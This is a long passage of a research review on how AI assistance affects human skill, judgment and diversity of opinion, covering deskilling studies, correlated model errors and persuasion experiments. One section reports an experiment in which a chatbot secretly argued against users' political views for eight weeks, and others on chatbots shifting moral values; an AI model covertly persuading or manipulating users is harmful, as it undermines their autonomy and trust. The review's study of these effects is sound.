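The amount of help also matters. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 American graduates logic puzzles whose clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone solved puzzles alone for eight minutes, practiced for 20 and then worked alone for another eight. During practice, some could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, others could do the same for three objects, and the rest had no AI.

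People who could get three positions did better during practice, and afterwards they did about as well alone, on average, as the control group. People who could get only one position seemed to do worse alone than the control group (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that this help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. It sometimes repeated information already given in a clue.

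An experiment that finds no average loss may have been too small to detect one. With about 42 people per group, an experiment would fail about six times out of seven to detect an effect as small as the one on fractions in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

The average may also hide a difference between stronger and weaker solvers. After the generous help, people who had started in the better half placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute, and those in the weaker half placed 2.6. Without AI, the figures were 4.8 and 3.4. The weaker solvers had asked for help sooner and more often. Wu and colleagues conclude that the AI widened the gap, but they report separate tests of each gap and no test of the difference between the two, so the widening could be due to chance.

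They also matched people who asked for help on more than 40% of the practice puzzles with people who never asked but had started out equally fast and accurate. The heavy users later got fewer objects right (4.2 out of 6, compared with 5.0) and took about 50% longer per puzzle. Light users did at least as well as the people matched to them. This pattern resembles the one for hints and answers and has the same weakness. People with similar first scores may still differ in patience or interest, and a bored participant might both ask for help often and give up on the final puzzles.

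### A month of discussing headlines

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on longer use. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same four with GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged four new ones alone. The researchers had removed beforehand the items that the AI got wrong.

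Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items at the end of each session, people did 15.3 points worse in week 4 than in week 0. They recognized the real items about as well as before but missed more of the fakes, which lowers d', a measure of how well they can tell the two apart.

The 15-point drop compares two tests that people took right after talking to the AI, one in the first session and one in the last, so it doesn't by itself show that a month of AI made them worse at spotting fake news. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes it as a comparison with performance before the study began. The items that people judged at the start of each session give a better idea of lasting skill, because in weeks 2 and 4 they hadn't used this AI for about two weeks. On those items, accuracy fell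 by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2. Some of the 15-point drop may therefore have come from tiredness or a dependence that wore off between sessions, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge.

The study also had no control group that judged the same headlines without AI, as the researchers acknowledge. People who spend a month judging headlines for a few dollars may get bored and careless with or without a chatbot. The later items may also have been harder. There were only 49 items in all, and each person saw two fakes per test, so one extra mistake lowered that person's score by 25 points. The results do support the claim in the paper's title that the conversations built no lasting skill, since scores showed no sign of improvement on either test.

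About a quarter of the participants (18 of 67) came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes. The researchers contrast this with the falling scores, but those are averages over all participants, so some of the 18 may have improved. The researchers also sorted participants into types fairly loosely, quoting the same person as an example of both "Growing Skeptics" and "Dependency Developers". Still, other studies also suggest that people misjudge what they learn with AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the Turkish students with AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. In the logic puzzles, weaker solvers with the generous AI were more convinced than stronger ones that they had found a strategy. Finding out whether an AI has improved users' thinking therefore requires testing them without it, not just asking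 them.

Rani and colleagues looked for ways an AI could talk that might build people's skill. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse on fakes during the conversation but better alone afterwards. Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance than AIs that "ask". The GPT Tutor result fits this claim, but the study by Rani and colleagues is weak evidence for it. The researchers didn't randomly assign the guiding questions, and the correlation with later accuracy (0.29, p = 0.047) was one of many they calculated.

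### Doctors who used AI every day

All of these people were new to the task or still learning it, but in 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported an apparent loss of skill among experts. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes their study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, their four centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, though the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

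The timing of the doctors' switch to AI wasn't randomized, so other changes could explain the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may look less carefully when they are busier. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the analysis couldn't adjust for. The later patients are known to have included more men, but that doesn't explain the drop, because doctors find more adenomas in men.

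Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker may keep waiting when the AI is off.

Yuichi Mori, who worked with Budzyń, also took part in a Norwegian study that supports this distinction between skill and habit. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

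| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The Polish doctors had been switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI.

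This is reassuring, but not conclusive. The confidence intervals allow for a drop of about 5 points in either group, almost as large as the drop in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden some harm. An editorial on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, likewise calls the results reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for research on AI and doctors' reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe as a way of generating hypotheses.

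### From fractions to arguments

None of these studies tested whether people could evaluate an argument after using AI. Fraction problems can be solved with a procedure that always works, judging headlines depends largely on knowledge of the news and on clues in the pictures, and finding growths depends on where a doctor looks. The reading questions and logic puzzles come closest, since they require people to work out what follows from what they have read. But no one had to decide whether a premise was true or whether a word had changed meaning.

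The effect on willingness to try seems the most likely to carry over to checking arguments. Checking an argument takes effort, and it is easier to give up on than a fraction problem. Someone who doesn't want to look for a counterexample can agree instead of pressing "skip", and may not notice that she has stopped checking. A permanent loss of the ability seems much less likely, at least for adults, who have argued with other people all their lives. Teenagers who learn to argue with a chatbot always at hand might never gain the ability, and for them the school experiment is probably a better guide than the study of doctors.

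### Which skills can people hand over?

A lower unaided score isn't always bad. In a reply to Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can attend to something else. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and to decide which growths matter. They compare this to calculators and autopilot. They consider this shift unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

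The same reasoning can apply to arguments. Nadia could let a chatbot find the statistics on farming, as she would once have asked a librarian to, and spend the time she saves thinking about the moral premises. If she gets worse at finding statistics, she may not have lost much of value.

Deciding what people can safely hand over to AI is harder than the comparison with calculators suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that students still need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions for them. People also need to be able to judge arguments so that they can notice when the AI's are bad. A pilot will usually know when the autopilot has failed, but a chatbot sounds the same when it equivocates. So there is a good case for letting AI find facts, as long as the source is reliable, but a much weaker one for letting it judge whether a conclusion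 follows from them.

### A retention test for arguments

A company that wants to know whether its safeguard preserves this skill could first have people judge valid and flawed arguments alone. It could then randomly assign them to spend a month in one of four ways:

- discussing arguments with the chatbot;
- discussing them with the chatbot and the safeguard;
- working through the same arguments alone;
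- doing none of this.

Comparing chatbot users with the group that does nothing shows whether the chatbot users lost skill or only failed to gain any. If they perform the same as that group after the month, they learned nothing, and if they perform worse, they lost skill. None of the experiments above had such a group.

Everyone would take one unaided test at the end of the month and another some weeks later. Both tests should include valid arguments as well as flawed ones, to distinguish people who can spot flaws from people who distrust every argument. Some flaws should be familiar ones in new subjects, like the shift in the meaning of "law", and others should be of a kind that never came up in practice. People could also write the strongest objection they can think of, and experts could rate it without knowing who had used the chatbot. Paying a random half of the participants for good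 answers would show how much of any drop in scores comes from not trying.

The test must also remove any safeguard that prompts users to reflect. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that people who reflect only when a system prompts them may come to depend on the prompt. For example, someone who names the weakest premise every day in response to a prompt may never look for it without one. To test this, researchers could have people summarize an ordinary article with a flawed argument in the middle and record who mentions the flaw without being asked.

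Such a study would need about 435 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on fractions in the second experiment. More than a quarter of the people in the headline study dropped out before the last session. At that rate, the company would need to recruit about 600 people per group. It should also check who drops out, because if the people who rely on the chatbot most are also the most likely to quit, the results from those who remain will make the chatbot look harmless.

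## Do users of the same model come to the same conclusions?

A chatbot can make each of its users more accurate and still make them less accurate as a group. When people judge separately, many of their mistakes cancel out in a vote or an average, but users of the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, so fewer of them cancel out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives its modern form. If each voter is right more often than chance and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

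Now suppose that 50 of them instead adopt the answer of one AI that is right 80% of the time. Average individual accuracy rises to about 70%, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the majority can be right only if all 51 of the other people are, which practically never happens. Smaller numbers of followers also do harm:

| People following the AI | Average individual accuracy | How often the majority is right |
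| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 50 | 70% | 80% |

If a study measured only individual accuracy, each row would look better than the one above it. The group loses just as much if the followers examine the AI's argument carefully but all miss the same flaw.

Following the AI can sometimes help the group. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the majority with 50 followers would be too, which is slightly better than a majority of 101 independent people. The theorem also implies that if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent people is right about 2% of the time. So on a question where most people share a prejudice, a good chatbot could help the group a lot.

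### Estimates that converge

People can also lose their independence by listening to each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and estimated each figure five times. Between rounds, they saw the other members' estimates for some questions, only the average for others, and nothing for the rest.

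Seeing what others had guessed made the students' estimates much more alike and made the students more confident. It did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. An identity explains how individuals can improve while the group does not:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

The errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the true number is 200 and two people guess 100 and 300. Each is off by 100, but their average is exactly right. If they then compare notes and both say 250, each is off by only 50, but their average is now off by 50 too.

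Later experiments gave conflicting results. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on both how people's first estimates are distributed and how much influence is concentrated in a few members. A chatbot that everybody consults is an extreme case of concentrated influence, though it may also know more than any of its users.

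### Counting independent opinions

If people's errors are correlated, a large group is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent people:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With r = 0.2, 100 people count as about five, and so do a million, because the result cannot exceed 1/r. In the example with 50 followers, 1,225 of the 5,050 possible pairs always err together, so r is about 0.24 and the 101 people count as about four.

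The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, so it is only approximate for a mix of followers and independent people. It also describes how much averaging reduces error, which is not quite the same as how often a majority is right.

Answers can vary widely without being independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread. If the truth is 200 and ten people guess between 250 and 700, their guesses vary a lot but are all too high.

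Correlated errors also make unanimous agreement among advisers weaker evidence that they are right. When five independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time all agree, they are right 88% of the time. Five copies of one such adviser always agree, so they are still right only 60% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues therefore propose comparing how often a panel disagrees with how often independent advisers would. For example, 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split, with at least two on each side, about 61% of the time. If a panel splits much less often, and researchers have ruled out easy questions and differences in accuracy as the cause, its members may be making the same mistakes.

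### Hard questions and shared evidence

Some questions are hard for everybody, so even people who have never influenced each other tend to get the same questions wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows one way to allow for this. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items.

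The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that people had found about equally difficult, the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explained little of the overlap. The nine models' majority answer was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). A simulation of models with the same error rates but independent errors predicted about 94%.

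Using another company's model would not have restored much independence. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. Better models may not help either, since *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable models made more similar errors.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks. The comparison favors humans because the answer key is the human majority. A mistake that most people share is scored as correct, so the remaining human errors look more independent than they are.

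*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. Some of that correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. For example, if two forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, even though neither could do better. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need human forecasts of the same events.

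### Did everyone find the truth?

Agreement among a chatbot's users may simply mean that it helped them find the right answer. To investigate this, researchers could randomly assign people to model A, model B or no AI and have them judge whether a large number of arguments are valid. They would then calculate how often two people in different pairings give the same verdict. The results might look like this invented example:

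| What happened | Both used A | One used A, one used B | Neither used AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users adopted their own model's mistakes | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Users found the truth more often | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Users adopted mistakes that both models make | 75% | 75% | 58% |

If agreement rises only among people who share a model, that model's peculiarities are probably responsible. If it also rises between users of different models, the users may have found the truth or adopted a mistake common to both models. Researchers can tell these cases apart with an answer key. Independent people who are right 70% of the time agree on 58% of equally difficult arguments, and if their accuracy rises to 85%, they agree on about 75%. Agreement of 75% is therefore harmless if accuracy has risen to 85%, but not if accuracy is still 70%.

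Researchers can also measure the loss to the group directly by drawing many random groups of 25 people from each condition and counting how often the majority is right. This requires no extra participants, but it does require enough arguments that the models are wrong about some of them.

### How similar are the models' answers?

Much of the evidence for homogenization comes from comparing what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, where 100% is the maximum. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

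Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that any two answers to the same request will resemble each other because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 80% for similarity, a level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In the new data, 80.5% of answers about time still mentioned a river. Neither team collected human answers, so nobody knows how many people would also have mentioned a river.

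*Argument Collapse*, by Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), compares the arguments made by humans and models. The researchers took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, with 1,039 essays by invited writers, and had five models answer the same questions. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which ones overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

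An argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group, so Kim and colleagues compared groups of equal size. Suppose exactly two of nine essays share an argument. If one of them is in a random sample of five, the other is missing from that sample half the time, so the argument counts as half unique.

The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates how much variety a population would lose by using AI, because newspaper editors have good reason to invite writers who disagree. The researchers also chose one representative argument per model, which hides any variety among that model's answers. When they asked for varied essays, between 45% and 82% of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the different arguments the human writers made.

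### Experiments with people who used AI

Models can give similar answers without making their users think alike, because users may reject or adapt what they read. An early experiment on users, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative and better written than stories written without AI, but the stories were also more similar to each other.

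For *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write one argumentative and one creative essay. Some worked alone, some received short suggestions from either ChatGPT or Claude, and some received suggestions from both, with a different role for each model. In an argumentative essay, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The researchers extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers:

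| Help with writing | Average similarity of ideas |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.735 |
| One model | 0.748 |
| Two models with different roles | 0.737 |

Ideas were significantly more similar with one model than without AI (p = 0.03), though the difference was small. The advantage of two models over one could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it might come from the different roles rather than using two models. The figures combine both kinds of essay, so we can't tell from them whether arguments in particular became more alike.

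Opinions have not clearly converged. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either policy proposals or travel with one of six models. Among those who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), but homogenization would have reduced the standard deviation.

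However, a chatbot that moved everyone 1 point in the same direction would leave the spread unchanged, so researchers also need to compare the average opinions of people who used different models. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models moved people. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The average changes also resembled those in earlier polls where citizens had studied balanced material and questioned experts. The models may therefore have moved people in the same direction partly by giving them good reasons.

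Users' opinions can also stay varied because the chatbot shifts toward each user's view. In the *Beyond One-Way Influence* experiment, conversations had no detectable effect on people's opinions, but the average gap between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's stated position changed. A chatbot that told all its users they were right would preserve the range of opinions without helping anyone to judge.

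Spiro looked for AI influence outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards those that AI models later gave. But people and models could both have been getting closer to the truth, so Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (AI forecast − earlier forecast)

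The coefficient b measures movement towards the truth, and c measures any additional movement towards the AI. The estimate for b was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for c was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07, so the test did not detect any AI influence. But the test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate. It also used the first forecasts after February 1, 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters are likely to have relied on it much.

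### The same words or the same reasons?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analyzed code submitted to Kaggle data science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of contestants' code became more alike. For example, contestants increasingly chose 42 as the starting value for random numbers. Their approaches to the problems did not converge in the same way. Essays could similarly come to share phrases but not ideas.

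An AI-edited text may not express its author's view. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that texts revised by language models can argue for entirely different conclusions from the originals. Researchers should therefore ask people for their conclusions and reasons separately, without AI, before comparing them.

A safeguard could also reduce the variety of users' conclusions. Showing both sides may help each user notice a weak premise, but if everyone sees the same two cases, they may all overlook a third position. Asking users to write down their own reasons first might preserve more variety. Berger and colleagues' tiebreaking procedure similarly keeps human and AI judgments separate before combining them.

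### Agreement on philosophical questions

Nadia's question about eating meat has no answer key, so researchers can't calculate the correlation of people's errors or check the jury theorem's condition that people are right more often than not. They can still measure how far people's conclusions differ, how many different reasons people give, and whether users of the same model miss the same planted flaws.

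None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different models and compared both their conclusions and reasons on a philosophical question. Kim and colleagues compared texts rather than users, and Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions on policy but did not count the reasons behind them. A better study would have people discuss Nadia's question with one of several models or think about it alone, then a few days later write down their conclusion and the considerations on both sides.

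The most informative reasons would be those a model leaves out. Nadia's four paragraphs don't mention that most farm animals would never have lived if nobody ate meat. Some people think this counts in favor of farming, at least when the animals have good lives, and others think it is irrelevant. If 15% of people who think about the question alone mention this point, but only 3% of the chatbot's users do, the chatbot has narrowed the debate, even if every user carefully assessed the argument they were given.

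## What do short laboratory studies miss, and what could fill the gap?

In a typical experiment on AI and judgment, a paid participant reads online about a topic the researchers chose, talks for a few minutes to an assistant she has never used before, and rates her opinion again. The researchers don't contact her afterwards. Nadia, by contrast, asked about meat because she wanted to know, may have used the same chatbot for a year, and will still be deciding what to cook long after the conversation ends.

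Reviews show that parts of this design are common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Participants in every trial made at least two decisions, but only 51 trials (18.6%) dealt with how people's behavior changes as they get used to the algorithm. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most persuasion research measures changes in attitude when people have no choice about hearing the AI.

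### What a short experiment does well

In a short experiment, random assignment lets researchers identify what caused a difference between groups. This is harder over several months, because participants drop out, switch to other chatbots and discuss the topic with friends. A short experiment is also cheap enough to repeat with new arguments, and researchers can plant a flaw in an argument and correct it within the hour.

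Short experiments are especially useful for ruling out safeguards. If a warning doesn't help attentive people who are seeing it for the first time, it probably won't help tired people who have seen it many times. The main exception is a safeguard that takes practice, such as asking users to find a counterexample, which might start to help only after several weeks.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

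Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can persuade people in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

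| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 4. The change of 0.034 standard deviations, which combines three questions, was only just statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test.

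Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because many people never encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home screen. 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

But this doesn't explain most of the gap. The secret instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average change would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual figure. The hidden arguments were also much weaker. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

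Timing may also have mattered, because people rated their views immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden mention. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, hearing it had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations. That is still well below 0.36, and the researchers warn against interpreting it causally because this group was not randomly selected.

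### Can we extrapolate from a single session?

The experiment by Velez and colleagues compared passing remarks with a conversation devoted to the topic, so it mainly shows how much a company could influence users by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. It doesn't show that open arguments become less persuasive outside the laboratory, so it would be a mistake to divide every laboratory result by ten.

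A distinction in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is useful here. To be persuaded, people must both receive a message and accept it. As a rough approximation:

effect on the population = share who have the conversation × effect on those who have it

A laboratory experiment exposes every participant to the AI and measures the effect. Outside the laboratory, exposure to political persuasion by AI can be tiny. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. People can also ignore the AI or close the window. Single-session results therefore greatly overstate how much a chatbot changes the views of a whole population.

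They may be roughly right about Nadia, because she raised the question herself and read the answer. However, people who choose to ask a question differ from people whom researchers assign to ask it. Those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics, and their views tend to be harder to change. But someone who asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong may be undecided and looking for an answer, in which case an experiment with assigned topics would understate the chatbot's influence.

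In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI is persuasive in studies but not in the real world, because otherwise we would expect to have seen signs of it by now. That may be right about political campaigns. But nobody would notice if a million people each changed their mind about a personal question after asking a chatbot, so the lack of signs is weak evidence about users like Nadia.

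### Trust and stakes

Months of use could make people more trusting, so single sessions with an unfamiliar assistant may understate its influence. In the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' experiment, average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The hidden persuasion later moved people who trusted the chatbot somewhat further (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Long use also gives people more chances to catch mistakes, but students who talked repeatedly with one assistant learned to distrust it only when someone told them the right answers.

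Low stakes probably bias results in the opposite direction. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against what they could lose if it is wrong. People are less likely to follow an AI blindly when a mistake might mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Participants who lose nothing by being wrong may therefore seem more gullible in a study than they would be when mistakes matter.

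But AI can still persuade people when their decisions have real consequences. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, although a donation is a smaller commitment than giving up meat.

### How long do changed moral views last?

An experiment that ends after a few minutes can't show whether a change of mind lasts. Two studies from April 2026 included a follow-up two weeks after participants had discussed moral questions with a chatbot.

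Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, and the other from whatever produces the most well-being overall. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations:

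| | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaning towards rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Leaning towards consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the gaps shrank by about 41% and 26%. The remaining effect is still large for one session. They interpret the lasting effect as "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement", but the follow-up can't establish this because everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. A person who had deferred to the chatbot could give the same answer two weeks later because she remembered it. New dilemmas would have been a better test. In a second experiment, the shifts did carry over to people's views on public policies, which suggests that people had absorbed more than verdicts on particular dilemmas. The study had no group with a neutral chatbot, so it shows how far apart the two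 chatbots pushed people, but not how far either moved them from the views they would otherwise have held.

The other study did have a neutral chatbot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

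| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted, and the researchers even say that they grew stronger, but the differences between the last two columns could easily be chance.

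A more serious concern is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so second ratings tend to be closer to the middle even without any persuasion. The acts that people discussed with the neutral chatbot had started near the middle, so their ratings would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Choosing at random whether the chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating, regardless of the first rating, would have avoided the problem.

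Other studies also find lasting effects. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The resulting difference in attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

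Ratings taken within minutes of a conversation probably overstate the effect that remains after two or three weeks, though more than half of the initial effect seems to last that long. Almost none of the evidence here shows what remains after a year. The rate of decay also matters for comparing safeguards. If people who work through an argument keep their new view longer than those who defer to the AI, a safeguard that gets users to think the argument through could look useless immediately after the conversation but valuable a month later.

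### Getting used to a safeguard

People notice a safeguard most the first time they see it. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated computer warnings. Single-session studies would then overestimate the safeguard's benefit.

Stress tests make this problem worse because they contain so many errors. If half the AI's arguments are bad, a user who heeds the warning soon learns that it is useful. If only one argument in 30 is bad, she sees 29 pointless warnings for each useful one, and ignoring them starts to seem reasonable.

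Wang and Baiocchi propose a way to measure such changes in trials of algorithms, and the same method could test safeguards. It has people start and stop using the algorithm at different times. Here are invented results for a safeguard after eight weeks, where d' is again the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones:

| Group | d' in week 8 |
| --- | --- |
| Never had the safeguard | 0.60 |
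| Got it for the first time in week 8 | 1.00 |
| Had it all along | 0.75 |
| Had it until week 7, then lost it | 0.50 |

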